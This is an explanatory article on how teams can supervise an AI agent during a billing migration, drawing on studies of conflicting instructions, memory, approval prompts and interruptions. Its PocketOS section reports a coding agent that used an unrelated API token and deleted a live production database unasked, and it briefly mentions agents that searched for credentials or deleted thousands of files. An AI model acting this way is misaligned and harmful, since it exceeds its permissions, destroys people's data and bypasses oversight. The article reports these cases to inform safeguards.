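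Yang and colleagues tested how 26 models handle this. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and the model must decide which instructions to follow. In another, it protects confidential information, such as salaries, that only some users are allowed to see. Others try to obtain it, sometimes by falsely claiming authority. In a third, it schedules a meeting among people who reveal their availability gradually. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the stronger models.

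| Model | Choosing the right instructions | Protecting restricted information | Helping authorised users | Arranging a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The first score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the instructions the model accepted that it should have accepted) with recall (the share of the instructions it should have accepted that it did accept). GPT-5.6 Sol also had more trouble carrying out people's requests when they conflicted, doing so correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% when they were compatible. The scenarios were artificial, another language model played the users in two of them, and companies have since released newer models.

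In the benchmark, the more senior person wins a conflict. Yang and colleagues warn against copying this rule at work, since it would reinforce existing inequalities of power. They want authority to come from an explicit policy that others can inspect, based on who owns a matter or has delegated it, and they want people to be able to contest the agent's decisions. There is a practical reason too. A finance director outranks the billing specialist but probably doesn't know which customers disputed a charge last week. The migration team might therefore divide authority by subject:

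| Subject | Whose instruction counts | If that person is away |
|---|---|---|
| Balances, refunds and disputes | The billing specialist | The account waits |
| Billing periods, system settings and the pace of work | The engineer on shift | The other shift's engineer |
| Pausing the agent | Anyone on the team | Does not apply |
| Restarting it | The engineer on shift | The agent stays paused |

The rule for pausing is less strict than the rule for restarting because an unnecessary pause delays work by a few minutes, while an unwise restart could bill customers twice. Whether a particular action needs a person's approval is a separate decision.

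Putting the table in the agent's instructions helps, but a message like "I'm covering for the billing specialist today" could still mislead it. The chat system can identify who is logged in, so it should pass that verified identity to the agent, and the billing system should reject changes the policy doesn't allow. Yang and colleagues argue for such external checks, but they found that written policies and filters had uneven effects, and they caution against assuming either is enough.

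### Memory and privacy

Memory saves a team from having to teach an agent its rules over and over, but the agent may also share what it remembers in the wrong place. Some teams used a single instance of Team Agent in several chats, with one memory shared across them. One participant worried that something the agent learned in a space with 20 people would come up in one with 1,500. Others moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't see.

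Team Agent's developers kept private conversations out of the context it used in group chats. This prevented leaks but made the agent less useful. As one participant explained, people tell a human programme manager things in private so that the manager can act on them without repeating them, and Team Agent couldn't do that. Another participant doubted that any fixed rule would work, because even engineers sometimes misjudge what they can share.

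Relying on the agent's discretion is risky because it can weaken as a conversation goes on. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A model can also protect information by refusing almost everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever disclosed anything it shouldn't, but often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer.

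The team can often give the agent an instruction without the reason for it. Suppose a customer tells the billing specialist in confidence that he is ill and can't deal with a new invoice this week. The agent needs to know only that it must not switch the account before Monday. It can then accommodate the customer without knowing anything private that it might reveal.

People also need to see what the agent has remembered. One participant asked Team Agent to respond less often and it agreed, but the participant did not know where it had stored the change. The migration team could keep the agent's standing instructions on a page everyone can read, with an author, a date and an expiry date for each entry. If an entry puts a discount code on hold "until Thursday", the evening shift can see who wrote it and ask whether it still applies.

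### When the agent may speak or act unasked

Team Agent did some of its most useful work without being asked. It found an obscure bug using an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that two people who were monopolising the conversation move to a side thread.

Other interventions showed how little the agent understood the teams' habits. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, which an executive would not be fixing. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. When two colleagues were enjoying a lively debate, it proposed a meeting. Neither wanted one, and declining a meeting with each other was awkward.

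An agent's emoji reaction can keep people from getting help. People use an emoji to show that they have seen a request or are dealing with it. When Team Agent reacted to requests for help, colleagues assumed someone was handling them and said nothing. "Really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all", one participant complained. The migration agent should therefore add a reaction only if it has taken on the work. If it can't help, it should say that the request still needs a person.

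People disagreed sharply about the friendly personality that developers had given Team Agent. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while another participant wanted no praise or excitement from it. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to "stop talking", it messaged the lead privately to ask that such feedback be private in future. The lead was impressed enough to share the message, and a colleague concluded that the agent "has a feeling". But when it privately criticised the tone of someone's sarcastic joke, a teammate was "freaked" out. Another participant felt obliged to be positive all the time in case the agent complained. It seems safer to start with an agent that has a plain manner and doesn't comment on people's behaviour, since a team that wants more warmth can ask for it.

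How the agent was introduced also affected how well people tolerated it. Participants who had helped decide how to use it were more patient with its mistakes, whereas one who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented its interruptions. Another objected that nobody on the team had agreed to receive direct messages from it. Team Agent could send these only to people on an approved list, but an administrator set up that list, so it could be configured correctly and still include people who felt that nobody had asked them.

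A common view is that an agent should earn its freedom to act. One participant compared it to a junior employee, who gets harder tasks after doing easy ones well. Some teams applied this by confining Team Agent to low-stakes work in their own chats, where they could correct its mistakes. The weakness of this approach is that an agent's abilities are more uneven than a person's. A participant noted that agents can be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong. An agent's success at debugging therefore doesn't show that it is ready to message executives.

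For its first batches, the migration agent might speak only when someone addresses it, except to make its required reports of mismatched balances and to say when it stops working on an account. If those reports prove accurate and useful, the team could let it remind colleagues about unanswered questions, and leave proposing meetings until later.

### Working on the same thing at the same time

People and agents sometimes work at the same time instead of taking turns. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this with professional designers using Figma, a program in which several people can edit one canvas.

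In the first study, ten designers built web pages with an agent that worked directly on the canvas and showed each step as it happened. They liked being able to watch, which let them spot misunderstandings early and prepare the next section while the agent finished the current one. Many also wanted to join in, because it was easier to show the agent a change than to describe it.

The agent tracked changes to the canvas without distinguishing its own from the designer's, so it sometimes misread or undid the designer's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while it worked. Many were already reluctant to intervene because they had learned from using other agents that interruptions cause trouble.

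For the second study, the researchers built CLEO, which keeps track of who did what. It handles edits in four steps:

1. When a designer gives it a task, CLEO compares the canvas with how it looked at the end of its previous task. Any difference must be the designer's work.
2. After each round of its own operations, it compares what those operations should have produced with what is now on the canvas. If it made a button blue and the button is green, it attributes the green to the designer.
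3. It then decides whether to change its plan. By default the plan stays the same. It changes only if the designer's edit clearly conflicts with the plan's overall goal or the designer has given a new instruction. In case of doubt, CLEO keeps the plan.
4. It continues working, under instructions not to delete, reverse or override the designer's changes unless the designer asks.

Suppose the plan is to make a page's header look more balanced. If the designer moves the logo, CLEO should leave it there and keep balancing the header around it. If the designer deletes the header and starts building a sidebar, the goal no longer makes sense, so CLEO should revise the plan.

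Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks and returned on another day to explain what they had done. They worked at the same time as the agent in 86 of the 255 turns (33.73%), where a turn covers the agent's work on one request. They edited the same element as the agent, demonstrated a change for it to follow, or completed a step it hadn't reached. They also copied parts of its unfinished work, or duplicated the whole piece to develop separately.

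Designers joined in partly because of the agent's errors. They also did so in 14.51% of turns because they wanted to see or use a result sooner, and in 9.80% because the work was ready for fine detail. But they often preferred to leave CLEO alone: they turned to other work at some point in 69.41% of turns, and in 76 turns they did only other work. A shared workspace should therefore let people join in without requiring them to.

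The studies can't establish that tracking edits made people willing to intervene, because they involved different designers and somewhat different tasks, and CLEO also let people stop it or give it new instructions while it worked. The researchers analysed the designers' behaviour but didn't measure how often CLEO attributed an edit correctly. CLEO can miss changes to nested elements because it receives full details only of the outermost elements on the canvas.

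### Two people and an agent on one customer account

The designers' experience suggests three rules for the migration, but the rules need some adjustment because a wrong invoice is much harder to fix than a misplaced logo.

Every field should have one owner. The billing specialist owns balances and the engineer owns billing periods, as in the table of whose instructions count. The agent copies both but doesn't own either. Anyone else who wants to change a field proposes the change to its owner.

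The team should be able to see which account the agent is working on and how far it has got. Son and colleagues suggest showing single operations when the work needs close attention and larger milestones when people are busy with something else. Each account could show one of five statuses: "waiting", "comparing", "ready to switch", "switched" or "on hold". The engineer could open the individual steps when needed.

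When edits conflict, the agent must never overwrite a person's change. It also has to work out whether the change affects only the data or the plan as well. CLEO's rule is to keep the plan when in doubt, which suits a design canvas, where someone can undo the result. In billing, doubtful cases should go on hold instead.

The billing system can make this more reliable than CLEO's method of comparing snapshots. Since the agent has its own login, the system already records who made each change. It can also give every record a version number that goes up by one with each edit. Before the agent switches an account, the system checks that the old record still has the version number the agent read. The old system must also block edits for the few seconds the switch takes, or someone could change the record between the check and the switch.

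Suppose the agent begins work on account 131, which has a balance of £240 and monthly billing, while the specialist and the engineer are both correcting it:

| Time | What happens | Version | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the account | 14 | Compares the balances |
| 10:02 | The specialist credits £40 for a disputed charge, leaving £200 | 15 | Tries to switch the account with the old balance; the system refuses |
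| 10:03 | The agent reads the account again | 15 | Accepts the specialist's figure and keeps its plan |
| 10:04 | The engineer corrects the billing period from monthly to annual | 16 | Puts the account on hold, because it may not switch annual accounts |
| 10:07 | The engineer sees that the balance differs from the morning report and changes it back to £240 | 17 | Shows both figures to the specialist and leaves the account on hold |

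Without the version check, the agent would have switched the account with a balance of £240, and the customer would have lost the £40 credit. The last edit, made by the engineer, shows why ownership matters. A rule that always accepts the newest change would have restored the wrong balance, and so would a rule that protects every human edit. The agent asks the specialist because she owns the balance.

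### Calling the agent an employee

Some companies give an agent a place on the organisation chart as well as an account. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its charts.

The researchers then ran an experiment and analysed the results of 813 managers. Each had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers were told they had been drafted by an AI tool the manager had used, others by an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others by a human employee called Alex.

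The label made no significant difference across all the managers, but it did among those whose organisations already list agents on their charts. In this group, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work had F1 scores for finding errors about 7 points (roughly 16%) lower than those who thought it came from a tool. Their rate of requests for further review, which cost them money if they had already caught most of the errors, was 22 percentage points higher. They also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

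Wiles and colleagues suggest that people check a tool's output as their own work but treat an employee's output as someone else's. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a manager Wiles and colleagues interviewed who worked with an agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Kevin can't face consequences, so asking that may leave nobody responsible.

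The result needs some caution because the affected group was small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, it had about 190 members, or some 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to organisations, so other differences between organisations could explain the pattern, although company size, industry and use of AI did not. The descriptions also said that managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had reported to them for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less because they imagined already knowing it.

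Press coverage has sometimes made the findings sound broader than they were. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report an 18% drop in errors found, and a published summary of their article doesn't mention that the effect was limited to one group. Fortune (2026) reports 7% more worry about losing jobs to AI and 10% less trust in how employers would use it. In the draft paper from March, such differences appeared only in the survey, and companies that call AI an employee may differ from the rest in other ways. In the experiment, calling AI an employee had no effect on worries about job security.

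*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while keeping people responsible for oversight. Fuller describes this as treating agents more like employees, but a team can do all of it without putting the agent on an org chart. Wiles similarly recommends, in an interview with Dunham (2026) in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that every agent belong to a person who answers for what it does. In the migration, each batch report could name the responsible engineer above the agent.

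### Training people to work with the agent

People also need practice, and a few small experiments indicate what kind helps. *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021) describes 30 teams of three, each with a person playing an autonomous agent. Some teams trained in coordination, some in judging how far to trust the agent, and the rest received control training. The teams trained in coordination worked faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Coordination training may therefore be more useful than training in how far to trust an agent.

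Guided practice also seems to work better than leaving people to explore. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on an unfamiliar logistics task. People who received early guidance on using the AI's help worked with it much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, and their teams tended to score higher. But two earlier pilot studies, reported in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024), found the same improvement in teamwork and no improvement in task results.

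None of these experiments involved an established team working with an agent for weeks, but they still support holding a guided session rather than sending a link to the manual. In the session, each member of the migration team could use the copied billing systems to correct an account while the agent is working on it, pause the agent, and find and delete something it has remembered. Two of them could then give it contradictory instructions about the same balance. The evening shift should also take part, since its two members will have fewer colleagues to ask when the agent puts an account on hold.

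## Deciding when the agent must stop and ask

The migration team has settled whose instructions count on refunds, billing periods and the pace of work, but it still has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. Each question takes a colleague's time, and the answer is useful only if the colleague checks properly before answering.

### Approval, limits and undo

A team can control an action in three ways. It can require a person's approval beforehand, set a technical limit that makes the action impossible, or let the agent act and keep a way to undo the result.

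A limit suits actions that the task never requires. The migration agent has no reason to delete records from the old billing system, so its login shouldn't allow it. A limit works even when nobody is watching, but it only covers actions the team thought of. It also doesn't keep an agent to its task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace and still did more than people had asked. An agent with write access to 20 accounts could tidy all 20 customers' addresses without being asked.

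Undo suits frequent actions whose effects stay inside systems the team controls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that lets Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edit files within a project without any check, because people can review those edits through version control. Undo works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. An engineer can switch an account back while its invoice is on hold, but once the customer has paid, switching the account back doesn't return the money.

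That leaves approval for actions that the agent sometimes needs to take, that nobody can reverse, and that depend on something a person knows. For the migration, the division might look like this:

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a record in the old system | Limit | The task never requires it |
| Switch a monthly account | Undo | The engineer can switch it back while the invoice is on hold |
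| Release a batch of invoices | Limit | The system holds them until the script has checked the batch |
| Email a customer about a disputed balance | Approval | Nobody can unsend it, and the billing specialist knows the history |

### What approval prompts catch

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and links such prompts to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Experiments that deliberately include bad requests are more informative.

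Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one case, the user has told an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

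| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

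Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging those facts around the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Setting rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts but let more overreach through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only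 about 40% of the overreach.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on everything. Part of that gap arises because anyone who had chosen "never" no longer saw the prompt. But even if the automatic blocks count as refusals, the people who wrote rules approved 58%. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show what caused the rest of the gap. It also counts as overreach some actions that people may have welcomed, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

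Some people respond to constant approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users had enabled to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

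### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many professional developers say they often approve some agent actions without close review, even though checking an agent's work is part of their job. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half, 105, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the less careful reviewers, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

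The survey covered seven types of action. Developers were most likely to approve access to the internet and outside services without close review (36% often did) and least likely to do so for the reading of passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Those who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes, were more careful about several risky types of action. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Differences in how much and how long they had used agents did not explain the gap.

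It is easy to read too much into the 61% figure, because it includes developers who approve web searches with little scrutiny but study every other request. Quick approval can also be sensible for a familiar action. The researchers didn't ask about allowlists, the settings that approve chosen actions in advance.

The sample also has problems. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific, without trying to represent developers in general, and 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions, dropping 251 because people had finished suspiciously fast. That filter may have removed some honest answers and missed some fraudulent ones. All the answers are developers' own reports of what they do.

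The survey also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability. But 59% asked for an agent that was bounded (34%), observable (35%) or reversible (19%), with some answers naming more than one. One developer wanted to set limits on what the agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action".

Some developers allowed agents much more autonomy than others did, whereas the kind of work made little difference. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. In the migration, the day engineer might let the agent email customers freely while the evening engineer reads every draft. Wu, Wermke and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on permissions.

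### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Experienced users may be shifting from approving an agent's actions to interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code use. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Blockchain News reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

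These figures fit Anthropic's explanation that people stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and step in when needed. They are evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes more cautiously that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Other explanations also fit. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and may have differed from other users from the start. They may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Someone who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing one, but someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Both averages could also rise if one group of users approved everything without looking while another watched closely and interrupted often.

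The figures also can't show whether supervision improved, because they don't include the mistakes people missed. They don't distinguish an interruption that stopped a disaster from one that corrected a file name. The data on automatic approval cover interactive sessions, in which a person could have been watching, so they may not apply to an agent that migrates accounts while the evening shift answers the phone.

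### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide whether the agent should stop and ask. Let p be the chance that an action goes wrong, L the loss if it does, c the loss from stopping to ask, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Asking is worthwhile when d × p × L is greater than c.

Suppose a batch has a 2% chance of an error that takes 600 minutes to fix. The expected loss is 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes, so a perfect safeguard would save an average of 12 minutes a batch. A prompt takes 3 minutes, mostly because it interrupts the engineer's other work. If she catches half the errors, the prompt saves an average of 6 minutes, which is more than it takes. If she catches only a tenth, it saves 1.2 minutes, and the team would do better without it. She has to catch more than 3/12, or 25%, of the errors for the prompt to save time overall.

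The catch rates in the experiments are all above 25%. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers refused 45% of the unsafe requests with the plainest display and 76% with the best one. In Yan's study, the rate was about 60% when people decided on every action and 33% when an "ask" rule triggered the prompt. But half of the requests in the first study were unsafe, and seven of the 18 in the second were overreach. With a 2% error rate, the engineer would see 49 good batches for every bad one, and her catch rate could easily fall below 25% once approving had become a habit. The team can measure this by including a few faulty batches in practice runs and counting how many she refuses.

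Wrongly refusing a safe request also wastes time. If each such refusal wastes 20 minutes, the plain display's 8.3% refusal rate for safe requests adds about 1.6 minutes to the time lost to a prompt, and the best display's 14.2% adds about 2.8. The better prompt then saves the team 3.3 minutes a batch, but the plain one saves only 0.8 and may be barely worth having.

The calculation also changes when another safeguard runs before the prompt. If the checking script catches 90% of the errors, the expected loss falls from 12 minutes to 1.2. A 3-minute prompt about the same errors then takes more time than it saves, even if the engineer catches every remaining error. So it makes sense to set up the other safeguards first and then work out which questions are still worth asking.

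Averages can mislead when a loss is very large. A 0.02% chance of losing 60,000 minutes (1,000 hours) of work also has an expected loss of 12 minutes, but a small company might not survive losing that much, so it is reasonable to spend more than 12 minutes preventing it. The error rate is also uncertain, because sixty practice batches without an error do little to rule out rates below 5%. At 5%, the expected loss is 30 minutes.

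### What the agent should ask

Checking its understanding of the task is often more useful than an agent asking permission for a single action. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Many wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous (57%) or before it changed critical or security-sensitive code (65%). For example, asking "Do customers who paid a year in advance count as monthly?" before batch 9 could prevent an error that 20 separate approvals might miss.

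When the agent needs approval, the request should contain what the reviewer would otherwise have to look up. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the action can be undone. A request to the billing specialist might read: "Email customer 212 that the £60 dispute is closed. On Tuesday you wrote to wait for the bank, and the bank has not replied. The email cannot be recalled." The system should fill in these facts from its records, since the agent may be wrong about them.

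The agent should treat silence as a refusal. It puts the account on hold and goes on with the others, and the specialist can answer several questions together when she has time. An approval should cover only the action she saw, and lapse if the account changes or the agent restarts. The software should not turn ten approvals in a row into a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

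### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in nine seconds.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the events. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it found a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud host, Railway. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. The agent deleted the live data with a single command, and Railway did not ask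 for confirmation.

The backups were on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

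Crane blames both Cursor and Railway for the deletion, and blames Railway more, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Many users on X blamed his own company. Crane argues that Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and that the agent broke written rules against taking them unasked. He also says every Railway token was in effect all-powerful.

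Railway disputes the last point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He also says Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. In his account, the agent misjudged what the task called for, and Railway's system carried out a valid request as it would for any other program.

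The agent made a bad decision. When Crane asked it why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and should have asked first. An explanation produced afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the decision. But the decision led to the loss of the database because PocketOS and Railway had each left a gap in their safeguards. PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup of its own stored elsewhere. Railway deleted data immediately when software requested it, although data a person deleted through its dashboard could be restored for 48 hours.

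| Control | What was missing | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Any confirmation by a person | A request that named the live database, sent to someone outside the agent's session |
| Limit | A token restricted to its purpose | A token that worked only in staging |
| Undo | A delay on deletions by software | The 48-hour delay that Railway has since added |

Approval is the least certain of these remedies. If the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, it would probably have said so in its approval request, and a busy person might have agreed. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" wouldn't help either, because an agent could enter the word itself. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.

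Interrupting the agent would not have worked. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was at his computer at the time and realised something was wrong when he received texts about failing systems. This was not an isolated case. Anthropic's internal records include an agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

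Before batch 1, an engineer on the migration team should search the agent's machine for stored passwords and tokens and remove any that the task doesn't need. She should log in as the agent, try to delete a dummy record from the old system, and check that the system refuses. She should also restore a backup stored where the agent's login can't reach it, because the team doesn't know whether it can undo a deletion until someone has done this.

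## Interrupting an agent and resuming its work

An agent that works for hours will sometimes stop before finishing. Someone on the migration team may pause it, or its session may crash with a batch half done. The team then has to resume the work without repeating or losing anything, and without breaking rules that people set before the stop.

### Four kinds of interruption

What the agent needs afterwards depends on what interrupted it:

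| Interruption | Example from the migration | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| A person pauses the work | The engineer stops the agent while she takes a call from a customer | The point the agent had reached, and the pause itself until someone lifts it |
| A person changes the goal | The billing specialist withdraws three accounts from the batch | The new instruction, and every earlier one that it doesn't replace |
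| The software compacts the agent's history | The session grows too long during batch 9 | The rules people have set, as well as the task and the progress so far |
| A tool or machine fails | The computer running the agent crashes | A record of every side effect, including any that was under way |

A side effect is a change the agent has made outside its own session, such as a payment or an email. Compaction happens because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the software replaces the history with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from there. Compaction is the easiest of the four interruptions to miss, because the agent never appears to stop.

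### How much an interruption costs

*ContinuityBench* (2026) turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of how well agents resume interrupted work. The agent first attempts each task without interruption. In further runs, the researchers stop it at a chosen point and have it resume from the task's current state. In some of these runs it gets no information about the earlier work, in others it gets a structured summary, and in others it gets the summary and a full history of its actions. The original benchmark's scoring determines whether the agent succeeded.

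In tests of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on customer service, everyday apps and command-line work, interruption cut the average success rate by about a third, from 41.7% to 28.0%. Newer models have since overtaken both and may resume work more reliably.

The summary alone beat the summary plus full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence that the summary alone is better, since a fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 18 flips about 24% of the time. It is stronger evidence that more history doesn't always help.

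The study names three ways in which resumed agents failed. Going by the names, they might look like this in the migration:

- **Conversational frame drift.** The agent loses its place in the conversation. It treats an instruction that the specialist gave on Tuesday, and that it has already carried out, as a new request.
- **Recovery churn.** The agent keeps working but gets nowhere. It compares the same 20 balances three times and switches no accounts.
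- **Over-steering from richer context.** Details of the history influence the agent too much. It reads that the old system timed out an hour ago and goes on putting accounts on hold, although the system has recovered.

A model's performance on uninterrupted tasks may be a poor predictor of how well it recovers. *Recovery-Bench* (2025) started agents from the environments and histories left by failed attempts. GPT-5 did comparatively badly on command-line tasks with a clean start, but significantly better when it had to recover from someone else's mistakes. To find out how well its agent resumes work, a team has to interrupt some of its practice runs.

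### When a person pauses the work

A pause has to stop the agent's actions as well as its messages. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for agents that talk with people, notes that silencing an agent does not necessarily stop a pending side effect. The migration team's pause button should therefore block the agent's access to both billing systems. A chat message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent reads it and complies.

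*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether five commercial voice agents would return to a task after an interruption. A simulated user interrupted each agent while it was reading out a five-item report, either to ask for a pause or to ask a question. The agents answered every question, but on average they resumed the report in only 49% of cases after a question, compared with 74% after a pause. Their instructions told them to resume in both cases. He, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a pause signals that the user wants to hear the rest, while a question gives the agent a second goal.

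Individual agents varied widely around these averages. GPT Live 1.0 resumed after every pause and 90% of questions, whereas Realtime 2 resumed after 5% of pauses and no questions. Each figure is based on only 20 cases. Some agents resumed but skipped part of the report. Gemini 3.8 Live, for example, resumed after 90% of pauses but left out 43% of the information. An agent may skip material because it counts everything it has sent to the user's device as said, including audio that the interruption cut off.

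The test measured whether agents finished a spoken report, and an agent that forgets to do so may still finish a migration. But agents can also leave written reports unfinished. Suppose the migration agent is listing eight mismatched balances when the specialist asks about the fourth. It answers her and never mentions the other four. If it numbers the items in the form "4 of 8", she can see that some are missing.

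The right way to resume also depends on what the person said. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of interruption and tests 27 configurations of voice models on them. After a correction, the agent should adopt the new value and carry on. After an objection, it should offer an alternative. After an "mm-hm", it should finish its sentence as if it hadn't been interrupted. OpenAI's models did this in 7–31% of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did it in 62–68%, but the newer Gemini 3 models in only 13–32%, so a team can't assume that an upgrade will improve how its agent handles interruptions.

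### When a person changes the goal

A new instruction may affect work the agent has already done. Zou, Miao and colleagues studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), using 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. About 60% of the way through a task, a simulated user added a missing requirement, revised a mistaken one or retracted an unnecessary one.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, completing 55% of the tasks in which the user added a requirement, compared with 13% when the message adding it never arrived. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed less than a quarter. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, and agents that failed often used much more text before giving up. Companies have since released newer versions of several of these models.

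An agent can acknowledge a change without making it. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at Randyland, a museum. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the map recalculate both times before answering.

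Success also rose with the number of interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 5% of tasks with none, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Every message contained a fact that the agent needed, so these results don't show that interruption itself helps. To measure how much the interruptions hindered the agent, the researchers would have to compare these runs with runs in which the user gave the full request at the start.

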